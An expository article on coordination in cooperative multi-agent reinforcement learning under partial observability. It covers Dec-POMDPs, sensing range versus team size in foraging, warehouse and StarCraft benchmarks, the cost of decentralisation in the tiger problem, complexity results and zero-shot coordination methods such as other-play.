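# Learning to coordinate from local information: sensing range, team size and performance in multi-agent systems

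## Teams whose members see only part of the world

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, game units or programs that act in the same environment. In a cooperative system, they share one goal. Each member usually perceives only its own surroundings. For example, a warehouse robot detects the shelves next to it, and a car detects the stretch of road within range of its sensors. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how such a group can learn to act well together even though each member has a limited view. Researchers now also study this problem in teams of language models, each of which receives only part of the relevant information.

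Most of the difficulty appears in a small example with four agents and two items of food on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. To collect an item, all four agents must stand next to it and lift in the same time step. They cannot send each other messages. An agent with a sensing range of 1 perceives the cells up to one step away in every direction, including diagonally. This 3x3 window covers 9 of the 100 cells, or fewer at the edge of the grid, so an agent can stand two cells away from a teammate who is waiting beside the food and perceive neither. With a range of 2, the window is 5x5 and covers at most 25 cells. Liao, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a task of this kind with ranges from 2 up to 10, where every agent sees the whole grid.

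### The standard model

Researchers model such tasks as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs, which go back to *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines a Dec-POMDP with nine components. The right-hand column gives these components for the grid, using Liao and colleagues' settings for the last two.

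| Component | Meaning | In the foraging case |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | the set of agents, $N$ in number | four agents |
| $S$ | the possible states of the world | where every agent and every item is, and the level (strength or weight) of each |
| $A_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | stay, move in one of four directions, pick up |
| $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ | the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ | a move shifts an agent by one cell; food disappears once enough agents lift it |
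| $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | the reward, one number for the whole team | the share of all food that the team picks up in this step |
| $O_i$ | the local observations agent $i$ can receive | the possible contents of its window |
| $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ | the probability of joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$ | no chance involved: the state fixes what each window contains |
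| $H$ | the horizon, or number of steps | 50 |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less | 0.99 |

Four agents with six actions each have 6⁴ = 1,296 joint actions per step, which would be manageable if every agent saw the full state. One could then work out the best joint action for each state and have each agent carry out its own part. Coordination is difficult because each agent observes only part of the state (see the observation rows of the table).

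In the foraging software, an agent's local observation is a list of numbers, with three for each item and each agent (horizontal position, vertical position, level). Two items and four agents therefore take 18 numbers. Positions are measured from the corner of the observing agent's own window, so two agents looking at the same food generally record different coordinates for it. Anything outside the window appears as (−1, −1, 0), as does food the team has already collected, so an agent cannot tell whether food with these values is out of sight or gone.

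Memory helps with this. An agent's history, written $h_i$, is the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far. It starts with the agent's first observation, then alternates between actions and observations up to what the agent perceives now.

Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after a given history. Bernstein and his co-authors left the agent's own actions out of the history. Amato notes that this loses no information as long as policies are deterministic, since the agent's past actions then follow from its past observations. If policies are stochastic, the history may need to include the actions.

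A reactive policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. With a sensing range of 1, a reactive agent that walks past food to look for teammates can no longer see the food after two steps, and it has no memory of where the food was. Reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use history, though in some simpler problems they do just as well. The usual alternative is a recurrent policy, a neural network that carries a learned summary of the history from one step to the next.

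The agents' policies together form the joint policy, and it has a particular shape:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The product means that, once the histories are fixed, each agent chooses independently of the others. Suppose all four agents can see both items, and each tosses its own coin to decide which to approach. They all choose the same item one time in eight. If they instead follow a fixed rule such as "take the one further west", they choose the same item every time. The agents have no shared source of randomness during the task, so any agreement must come from their policies or their observations. Every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so randomness is never necessary.

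The team's return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Because all agents share the same reward, no agent gains by working against the others. An agent that fails to reach the food either lacks information or has a poor policy. The definition has barely changed in 25 years. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses essentially the same one, and the state fully determines the observations, as in the grid.

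### Hidden, split and silent

"Partial observability" covers several situations that call for different remedies. The grid makes it easy to pull them apart.

Part of the world may be hidden from the whole team. At range 1, four agents' windows cover at most 36 cells, so at least 64 cells lie outside every agent's view at any moment. If the food is in one of those cells, the agents cannot find it by pooling what they see, and at least one of them has to explore.

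The information may instead be split among the team's members. If one agent with a sensing range of 2 stands at the centre of each quarter of the grid, the four 5x5 windows cover the whole grid without overlapping. Each agent sees only a quarter of the cells, so one agent sees the food and the other three do not. The team can still fail, even though its joint observation contains every cell.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) classifies team problems by observability and communication. A problem is individually observable if each agent's own observation always determines the state of the world, collectively observable if the agents' joint observation always does, and collectively partially observable if neither is guaranteed. (The tiled grid is collectively observable only while the agents stay at their posts.) Communication can be impossible,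 free, or available at some cost. The Dec-POMDP has collective partial observability and no communication, which is the least favourable combination.

Messages let agents combine what they see, but cannot reveal what none of them sees. Pynadath and Tambe prove that when messages carry no penalty and arrive at once and intact, a team can do no better than have every agent send its whole observation at every step. The team then acts like a single agent with four windows. This solves the problem entirely on the tiled grid, but at range 1 it still leaves 64 cells unseen.

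In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) measured how trained teams behaved in 37 benchmark scenarios. They found that hidden facts about the environment and hidden information about teammates make tasks difficult in separate ways.

In a team that works from local information, each member's action depends only on its own history. Members observe different things and exchange no messages, and the world may also contain things that none of them sees. They can still learn something by watching each other, as when a teammate stands still beside food, but Pynadath and Tambe count such a team as having no communication. Some experiments do allow messages. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, keeps the 3x3 window but studies agents that can exchange them. Results from such teams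 bear on a different question from results with silent teams.

### Learning by trial and error

These policies are learned through reinforcement learning rather than written by hand. An algorithm runs the task repeatedly, records how much reward each action led to, and adjusts the policy so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly. Others learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given situation, and then pick the action with the highest estimate. *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) describes both families. Algorithms in both need only to try actions and observe the reward, without a description of the rules.

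Learning to coordinate takes many attempts. In the foraging case, four untrained agents already standing around the food and choosing at random among their six actions all lift at once in one step out of 1,296 on average. Until they first succeed, their reward is always zero, so they have nothing to learn from. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2021) trained algorithms for between 2 and 20 million time steps on foraging tasks, and between 4 and 40 million on harder ones.

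The simplest way to train a team is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own learning algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing even though the rules of the grid stay the same. This problem, which a lone learner does not face, is called non-stationarity. Suppose agent A learns to wait beside food because agent B tends to arrive within a few steps. If B's training then shifts it towards searching the far side of the grid, A may see the same window and take the same action as before but no longer get the reward. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that non-stationarity does most damage when an algorithm trains on a store of old episodes, since these show teammates behaving in ways they have since dropped. A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which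 the algorithm uses every agent's information during training but the finished policies use only local observations.

### Three test environments

Much of the evidence on sensing range comes from three benchmarks, and "range" and "one more agent" mean something slightly different under each one's rules.

The opening case uses **Level-Based Foraging**, in which agents and food items have levels. A group can collect an item if its members stand next to it, lift together, and have levels that add up to at least the item's level. In ordinary mode, a high-level agent can collect low-level food alone. In the cooperative mode defined by Papoudakis and colleagues, all agents must work together to collect each item, and they advise against using this mode with more than four agents. Other versions are less strict. For example, *LLM-Guided Communication* sets each item's level to the sum of the three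 lowest agent levels, and includes a task with six agents and four items on an 11x11 grid.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of food collected, weighted by level. Underneath lies a formula for each agent's part in a pickup:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{food level} \times \text{level of agent } i}{\text{sum of all food levels} \times \text{sum of the lifting agents' levels}}$$

If agents of levels 1, 1, 2 and 2 lift one of two level-6 items, they earn 1/12, 1/12, 1/6 and 1/6 respectively. These rewards add up to one half because the two items are equal. In the cooperative benchmarks, every agent receives the same reward signal, which doesn't show these individual shares. Each agent sees the whole map by default, and experimenters must turn on the limited window. Liao and colleagues compared default ranges of 6 and 10 on the 10x10 grid.

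**Multi-Robot Warehouse** puts robots in a grid of shelves. At any time some shelves are requested, by default as many as there are robots. A robot has to find a requested shelf, carry it to a goal at the bottom of the map, and return it to an empty place before it can fetch another. It can turn left or right, drive forward, load or unload, or do nothing. Each delivery earns 1 point, so the score is the number of deliveries in a 500-step episode. The reward is very sparse because a robot must get a long chain of actions right before it earns anything.

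The default sensing range is 1, so a robot sees 9 cells of the 10-by-11 "tiny" warehouse, though it also knows its own position. Liao and colleagues used teams of two and tried ranges up to 5. A range of 1 is still usual. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for example, lets agents see one cell in each direction in both the warehouse and foraging.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) tests agents in short battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's scripted AI commands the enemy army. The 14 scenarios range from two units against a single stationary defender to 27 marines against 30. An agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy, and medical units heal instead of attacking. The score is the win rate, and running out of time counts as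 a defeat. The default training reward is based on damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for winning.

Sensing range here is the radius of a circle around the unit. The standard sensing range is 9 and the shooting range is 6, so units normally see an enemy before they can hit it and have to learn to approach. An agent receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit within the circle, as well as the latest actions of its allies there. It cannot distinguish a teammate outside the circle from a dead one. Liao and colleagues extended the radius to 15 and 21.

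The environments also differ in how sensing range and team size affect the length of the policy's input. In the warehouse, an observation has 8 numbers about the robot itself and 7 for each visible cell, so 71 at range 1 and 855 at range 5, however many robots there are. In foraging, a longer range replaces placeholders with real positions without adding any numbers, but each additional agent adds three numbers to every agent's observation.

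### See more, or be more

Someone equipping a foraging team on a fixed budget has to weigh sensing range against team size. Four agents with range 2 observe up to 100 cells per step in total, about the same as eleven agents with range 1, which observe up to 99. The larger team can use cheaper sensors but needs seven more agents. Liao and colleagues suggest that finding the right range in simulation could guide the design of real sensors, where longer range costs more.

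A policy also has to learn to use the information it receives. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several observation settings in StarCraft and in MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles, and found that a broader view did not necessarily improve learned performance. Extra agents create another difficulty, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Going from four foragers to eleven raises the number from 1,296 to about 363 million.

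An extra agent also does more than add observations. It can carry a shelf or absorb enemy fire, and it can get in the way. The benchmarks make these effects hard to isolate. Adding a robot to the warehouse adds a requested shelf by default, and each StarCraft scenario fixes the size of both armies, so a larger team requires a different scenario. With those complications in mind, the question is whether the same resources help a team more when they extend each agent's sensing range or when they add agents with the original range.

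## What a team loses when information is split among its members

Four agents posted at the centres of the grid's quarters see all 100 cells between them, yet three of the four do not know where the food is. To measure what this costs, compare them with an identical team whose members all receive everyone's observations at every step. Let $V_{\text{private}}$ be the highest expected return when each agent acts on its own history, and $V_{\text{pooled}}$ the highest when every agent can act on all the histories together. The cost of decentralisation is the difference:

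$$C = V_{\text{pooled}} - V_{\text{private}}$$

Both terms assume the best possible policies, so $C$ leaves out any failure of learning. It also isolates the effect of splitting the information, because the pooled and private problems share one underlying model and differ only in their histories and policies (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026, *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*). If $V_{\text{state}}$ is the best return when every agent sees the whole state, then $V_{\text{state}} - V_{\text{pooled}}$ is the separate loss from facts that nobody on the team observes.

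### Two agents and two bits

The smallest useful example has two agents and one time step. Each agent sees its own fair random bit, independent of the other agent's, and then outputs 0 or 1. The team scores 1 if both agents output the AND of the two bits, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Otherwise the team scores 0.

If both agents always output 0, they succeed in three of the four equally likely cases and fail only when both bits are 1. To succeed in that case, each agent must output 1 whenever its own bit is 1. But then the team fails on (1, 0), because the first agent outputs 1, and on (0, 1), because the second does. The best score private policies can achieve is therefore 3/4. Randomising does not help in this or any other Dec-POMDP.

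If agent 1 sees both bits, it always knows the right answer, but agent 2 still sees only one bit. If agent 2 outputs 1 when it sees a 1, the team fails on (0, 1), and if it outputs 0, the team fails on (1, 1), whatever agent 1 knows.

| Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | Best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| its own bit | its own bit | 3/4 |
| both bits | its own bit | 3/4 |
| its own bit | both bits | 3/4 |
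| both bits | both bits | 1 |

Splitting the information lowers the team's score by 1/4 here. Giving the extra bit to one agent doesn't change the score until the other agent has it too, which raises the score by 1/4. If the score depended only on agent 1's answer, giving agent 1 the bit would be enough to raise it from 3/4 to 1. So when a task requires agents' actions to match, information can be useless to one agent until a teammate also has it. In cooperative foraging, for example, a forager that spots distant food gains nothing if the three teammates it needs neither see the food nor work out where it is from the forager's movements.

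### Why an ideal team never loses by seeing more

In the table, no row scores below the first. This holds for every Dec-POMDP, and the argument takes four steps.

1. Each agent can recover its old observation from its new one. For agent $i$ there is a function $f_i$ with $o_i = f_i(o'_i)$, where $o'_i$ is the richer observation.
2. Nothing else about the task changes. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards stay as they were.
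3. Any joint policy $\pi$ for the old observations therefore has a copy for the new ones. Each agent applies $f_i$ to everything it has observed, discards the rest, and acts as $\pi_i$ prescribes. The copy produces the same actions with the same probabilities, so it earns the same expected return.
4. The best joint policy for the new observations is at least as good as any particular one, including the copy of the old optimum.

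In symbols, writing $\pi^*$ for the old optimum and $\pi^* \circ f$ for its copy:

$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') \;\ge\; J(\pi^* \circ f) \;=\; J(\pi^*) \;=\; \max_{\pi} J(\pi)$$

The first step holds for a longer sensing range because a 5x5 window contains the 3x3 window with the same centre. In the foraging software, the agent must first recalculate each position relative to its own, and can then drop anything more than one step away. The first step also holds for pooling, because the joint observation includes each agent's own observation. $C$ is therefore never negative.

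The proof compares optimal policies, which a real procedure may not find. Suppose both agents in the two-bit game have settled on always outputting 0, and both are then shown both bits. If only agent 1 starts to output 1 on (1, 1), the team still fails that case because agent 2 outputs 0. The same is true with the roles reversed, so neither agent gains by changing alone. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, describe planning methods that improve one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. Such a method guarantees only a joint policy that no single agent can improve, so in this case it would stay at a score of 3/4 even though a perfect score is possible.

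The second step also assumes that processing more information takes no energy or time, so it fails if a wider sensor drains the battery or delays the agent's next move. Even when the step holds, an agent has to learn which inputs to ignore, which is one reason the performance of trained teams can fall as their views widen.

The third assumption is that the agents are a team. The copy in step 3 works because the teammates keep their old policies. They have no reason to change them when they share a reward, but rivals might. For example, two cautious people who each hold a lottery ticket, one of which must win, may agree before the draw to split the prize. If one of them is known to have seen the result, the other should refuse, because the informed holder would offer to split only if their own ticket had lost, and so the extra information prevents a deal that both wanted.

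### The tiger problem

For a task with several steps, the usual example is the decentralised tiger problem, which Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced in 2003. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure behind the other, with equal probability. At each step, each agent listens or opens a door. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Neither agent observes what its teammate hears or does. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives these rewards:

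| Joint action | Team reward |
|---|---|
| both listen | −2 |
| both open the treasure door | 20 |
| both open the tiger door | −50 |
| they open different doors | −100 |
| one opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| one opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

In that paper's variant, the episode ends when a door opens. The figures below are for the standard version, where the tiger then moves to a random door and the game continues without either agent observing the reward.

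With two steps, the agents can listen once and then act. The sounds they hear match 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and when they match, they are correct 97% of the time. A team that pools its observations opens a door if the sounds match and listens again if they don't, for an expected return of 10.8. Agents with private observations cannot tell whether their sounds match. If each acts on its own sound, they open different doors 25.5% of the time, and the average reward for the second step is −12.2. Their best option is to listen twice, for a return of −4.

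With three steps, the best private plan is for each agent to listen twice and open a door only if it heard the tiger on the same side both times. This plan earns 5.1908, the optimal value that Oliehoek and colleagues report. Under the best pooled plan, which earns 13.0, the agents also listen twice, then open a door unless the four sounds are tied two against two. Both teams incur the same penalty for listening and receive four sounds of the same quality. The pooled team opens the treasure door together 89% of the time, compared with 52% for the private team. In another 38% of cases, exactly one member of the private team opens a door while the other is still listening because it heard one sound from each side.

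| Steps | Private | Pooled | Cost of decentralisation | State visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.0 | 10.8 | 14.8 | 40 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 7.8 | 60 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 22.7 | 17.9 | 80 |

The private values for three and four steps are the optima published by Oliehoek and colleagues (4.8028 for four steps). The other values follow from the rewards by backward induction, which finds the best action at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on. For five steps, the same calculation gives a pooled value of 26.81. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis obtained 26.80 with an approximate solver in *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication*.

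The loss from decentralisation does not rise steadily with the number of steps. With four steps, the pooled team can open a door as soon as the first two sounds agree and still have time for a second round. The private team's value falls when a fourth step is added, because the team cannot wait without a penalty and each extra step of listening subtracts 2 from its reward. In this problem, teams lose more from what no member observes than from splitting the observations. With three steps, a team that could see the tiger would earn 60. Hiding the tiger lowers this by 47, and splitting the observations lowers it by a further 7.8.

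Late sharing recovers part of the loss. Oliehoek and colleagues proved in 2011 that a team whose members learn each other's observations after $k$ steps can do at least as well as one that waits $k+1$ steps. The delay can range from zero, where observations are pooled immediately, to unlimited, where they stay private. In the paper on delayed communication, a one-step delay lowers the tiger value from 26.80 to 10.68 when the problem lasts five steps, and from 93.59 to 53.16 when it lasts fifteen. An agent that has just heard the tiger on the left must act before it learns whether its teammate heard the same. Since fully private agents cannot beat agents that share one step late, 10.68 is also an upper bound on the private value for five steps, so decentralisation lowers the value there by at least about 16.

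Agents don't need to share information that both have from the start. In a skewed version of the game, both know that the tiger begins on the left with probability 0.8, which raises the optimal private value with four steps from 4.8 to 11.2.

### How hard it is to find the best private policies

Oliehoek and colleagues solved the three-step tiger problem in a fraction of a second, but with four steps the same search took between 53 minutes and five days, depending on the version. The search slows because the number of policies grows so quickly with the number of steps. A deterministic policy specifies an action for every sequence of sounds the agent might have heard. With two possible sounds, there are $2^h - 1$ such sequences over $h$ steps, counting the empty one, so with three actions each agent has $3^{2^h-1}$ policies. Two agents therefore have about 4.8 million pairs of policies for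 three steps, 2 × 10¹⁴ for four and 4 × 10²⁹ for five. Better algorithms examine only a small part of this space, and *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) reports exact solutions for six steps.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* shows that no algorithm can avoid such growth in general. Its main theorem is about deciding whether a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon has a joint policy whose expected return is at least a given target $K$. This problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one, even when the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

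NEXP stands for nondeterministic exponential time. A question belongs to this class if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in time exponential in the length of the problem's description. Here the certificate is the joint policy, which may be exponentially long, but a computer can still write it down and calculate its expected return in exponential time. "Complete" means that the question is in the class and that every other question in the class can be efficiently translated into it. NEXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so the theorem, unlike most hardness results, does not depend on an open conjecture such as P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists believe that NEXP is also larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If they are right, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

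| Who sees what | Complexity with a finite horizon |
|---|---|
| every agent sees the state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| pooled observations, part of the state hidden | PSPACE-complete: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| private observations that together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| private observations, part of the state hidden from everyone | NEXP-complete |

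The first and third rows can describe the same task. If the agents' observations jointly determine the state, nothing is hidden from the team as a whole. The planning problem is then tractable when the agents pool their observations, but it falls in the hardest class in the table when each agent must act on its own observations alone.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles of given types can fill an $n$ by $n$ board so that a particular type goes in the corner and every pair of neighbours is compatible. Because $n$ is written in binary, a short description can specify a huge board. For example, 21 binary digits are enough for a board with more than a trillion squares.

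In the game, the environment picks two squares at random. It reveals the position of one to agent 1 and of the other to agent 2, a bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile type for its square. The team loses a point in any of these cases:

- the squares are the same and the tiles differ
- the squares are neighbours and the tiles are incompatible
- the first square is the corner and its tile is the wrong type

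Otherwise it scores zero. An agent doesn't know which square its teammate has received, so its answer must fit any answer the teammate might give for the same square or a neighbouring one. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both have memorised the same complete, valid tiling. A joint policy with an expected return of zero therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so deciding whether one exists is as hard as solving the puzzle. If both agents could see both positions, almost all the difficulty would disappear, because they would need only two tiles that fit each other for each query.

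In this version of the game, neither agent sees how the two squares are related. To extend the theorem to teams whose observations jointly reveal the state, the 2000 conference paper added a third agent, which sees everything but has only one action and cannot influence the game. As with the fully informed agent in the two-bit example, its knowledge doesn't help its teammates. This left the two-agent case open. The 2002 journal version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, with Robert Givan as an additional author, settled that case by making the agents repeat their positions bit by bit after they have named their tiles. The environment uses these repetitions to compute whether the squares are neighbours. It can then show both agents the result, because they can no longer change their tiles. To deter false repetitions, the environment stores one randomly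 chosen bit of each position, without showing an agent which of its own bits was chosen, and deducts a point for a mismatch.

### What the theorem leaves open about a given task

NEXP-completeness describes the worst cases of Dec-POMDPs, a family that includes encoded tiling puzzles. It does not show that any particular warehouse or battle problem is that hard. The two-bit game is also a Dec-POMDP, and it can be solved in a few lines. Solving times can differ even between problems of the same size. With four steps, Oliehoek and colleagues' fastest search took 53 minutes on the ordinary tiger game and 15 minutes on the skewed one. It took less than a hundredth of a second on a simpler four-step problem in which two nodes share a communication channel.

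Some classes of task are easier too. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, sort decentralised problems into classes ranging in complexity from NEXP to P, and give two algorithms that find optimal policies for useful classes in polynomial time. Tasks in which agents affect one another only locally can also be easier. Tessera and colleagues point out that worst-case hardness does not imply that a specific benchmark is difficult in practice.

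Finding a policy that is guaranteed to be close to optimal is also NEXP-hard in general. Reinforcement learning offers no such guarantee, so it may find an excellent policy for a task without anyone being able to show how far from optimal it is.

The difficulty of finding the best policies also doesn't indicate how much the team loses by having to use them. When the tiling puzzle has a solution, the optimal private policies score zero, and pooling information could not improve on that. The team therefore loses nothing by decentralising, even though it may be impossible for any computer to find those policies. The two-bit game is trivial to solve, but splitting the information loses the team a quarter of the game's value.

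### Team decision theory

Economists were studying this problem decades before anyone defined the Dec-POMDP. Jacob Marschak began to develop a theory of teams in the 1950s, and he and Roy Radner set it out in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Their typical team is a firm whose members know different things about prices or demand but share one payoff. Member $i$ observes $y_i$ and acts by a decision rule $\delta_i$, and the firm wants the rules that maximise

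$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(s, \delta_1(y_1), \dots, \delta_N(y_N))\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the world and $u$ the shared payoff. The two-bit game fits this form exactly. Marschak and Radner treated the information structure, meaning who observes what, as something a firm can buy. Its value is the best expected payoff it permits, to set against what it costs to gather and pass on the information. A designer choosing a sensing range for a team of robots faces the same calculation.

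Radner showed in 1962 that a team is easy to optimise if its payoff is quadratic and concave in the actions (a smooth hill with a single peak) and its observations are jointly Gaussian. Rules that no member can improve alone are then also the best for the team, and they are linear in the observations. The two-bit game lacks such a payoff, which is why its agents can get stuck with rules that are not the best for the team.

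Radner's members all act once, and none of them affects what another observes. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen studied a problem in which one member's action does affect what another observes. A first controller observes a random starting point $x_0$ exactly and can shift it to $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$, with a penalty of $k^2 u_1^2$. A second controller observes $x_1$ through Gaussian noise and guesses its value, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The system is linear, the penalties are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. Under these conditions, a linear rule is optimal for a single controller that remembers all its observations. Witsenhausen proved that with two controllers, nonlinear rules beat every linear one for some settings of his problem.

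With $k = 0.2$ and standard deviations of 5 for the starting point and 1 for the noise, the best linear rules have a cost of about 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive starting point to +5 and every negative one to −5, the second only has to distinguish +5 from −5, which it can almost always do despite the noise, and the total cost falls to about 0.40. With pooled observations the cost would be zero, since the second controller would have the starting point and the first could leave it unchanged. The two controllers cannot exchange messages, so the first incurs a cost to move the system to a position the second can identify.

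## How agents coordinate on what they can see

Agents with only local observations can coordinate during a task in several ways. One is to move the system to a recognisable position, as Witsenhausen's first controller does. They can also use their own past observations, habits formed in training, their teammates' behaviour, marks left in the environment, or chance.

### Memory and belief

An agent with a memory can work out facts that no single observation reveals. Its belief is the probability it assigns to each possible state, given its history. In the tiger problem, each agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each door. When it hears the tiger on the left, it multiplies each probability by the chance of hearing that sound, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

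$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{sound on left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

A second sound on the left raises the belief to 0.97. A sound on the right would return it to 0.5.

An agent acting alone needs to keep only this belief from its history, and *When to Communicate* (2026) calls the belief the sufficient statistic for optimal decisions. A team member needs more, because its reward also depends on teammates whose beliefs differ from its own. For example, in the best three-step plan, each agent listens twice and opens a door only if both sounds agree. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice is 97% sure that the tiger is there. But there is only a 70% chance that its teammate will also open the right-hand door, a 26% chance that it will keep listening, and a 4% chance that it will open the left-hand door. The agent can calculate these chances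 only if it knows its teammate's policy. Given these chances, opening the right-hand door earns 11.1 on average, compared with 3.7 for listening again.

Beliefs can also go out of date. In the standard version of the game, opening a door sends the tiger to a random door, and an agent does not find out when its teammate has done this. If an agent is still listening at the third step, there is a 74.5% chance that its teammate has just opened a door. In that case, the sounds the agent heard earlier are no longer evidence of where the tiger is.

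How much memory a team needs varies greatly between tasks. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, gave each agent a fixed number of memory states. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and its next memory state from its current observation and memory state. With only one memory state, the policy is reactive. These are the team's returns over 100 steps:

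| Memory states per agent | Tiger | Box pushing | Mars rovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −123.0 | 2,228.6 | 252.6 |
| 2 | 120.3 | 2,352.2 | 252.0 |
| 3 | 145.1 | 2,410.7 | 253.9 |
| 4 | 152.0 | 2,421.3 | not tested |

In the tiger problem, one extra memory state turns a heavy loss into a gain, and the best known policies with full histories earn 170.9. The other two problems have far more states and observations, yet four memory states improve box pushing by only 9%, and memory makes almost no difference to the rovers. (An agent can always ignore extra memory, so the rovers' slight dip with two states comes from the search method, which can stop at a local optimum.) Many benchmarks resemble the rover problem in this respect. Tessera and colleagues found that reactive policies matched those with memory in over half of their scenarios.

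### Conventions

Two agents with identical, correct beliefs may still have to choose between equally good plans. If they have to cover two targets, a rule such as "the left agent takes the left target" determines which agent covers which target. Agents can learn such a convention by training together and follow it without exchanging messages.

Agents can follow a convention only if they can observe what it refers to. With a sensing range of 1, an agent two cells from its teammate cannot tell which of them is on the left. A rule based on the agent's own position, such as "an agent in the western half takes the western target", avoids this problem but fails when both agents are in the same half.

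Conventions also fail with unfamiliar partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself, the pair settles on one of the nine and scores 1. A pair from another training run will probably settle on a different lever. If both players pick at random among the nine, they match one time in nine. Strangers would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

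Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, discourages arbitrary conventions by relabelling the game during training. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling of things that are interchangeable under the rules. Always choosing "lever 4" no longer works if the partner's lever 4 is a different lever, so both agents learn to choose the one that pays 0.9.

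They also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints. Self-play agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with partners from other training runs. One agent gave a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the score with new partners to 15.32, or 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

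Agents trained separately with other-play can still fail to coordinate. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that several incompatible policies can maximise the other-play objective, and nothing ensures that separate runs choose the same one. They proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but concluded that the formal problem does not capture the original aim, which was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) reports that agents trained to avoid conventions fail with partners who use them.

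Without a convention, agents sometimes have nothing to coordinate on. In a game from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two agents have to pick the same card out of five. Agents trained by self-play always succeed with their training partners but do no better than chance with strangers. Agents trained by other-play do no better than chance with anyone. The paper's method also gives each agent a map of where its partner's neural network attends, and its agents succeed 87% of the time with training partners and 82% with strangers. Since the map comes from inside the partner's network, it is effectively a message from the partner.

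A wide view does not solve the problem either. The same paper tested two foragers that could both see the whole 12x12 grid, which held eight items that each took both agents to collect. Agents trained the ordinary way scored 0.36 with their training partner and 0.23 with a partner they had not trained with.

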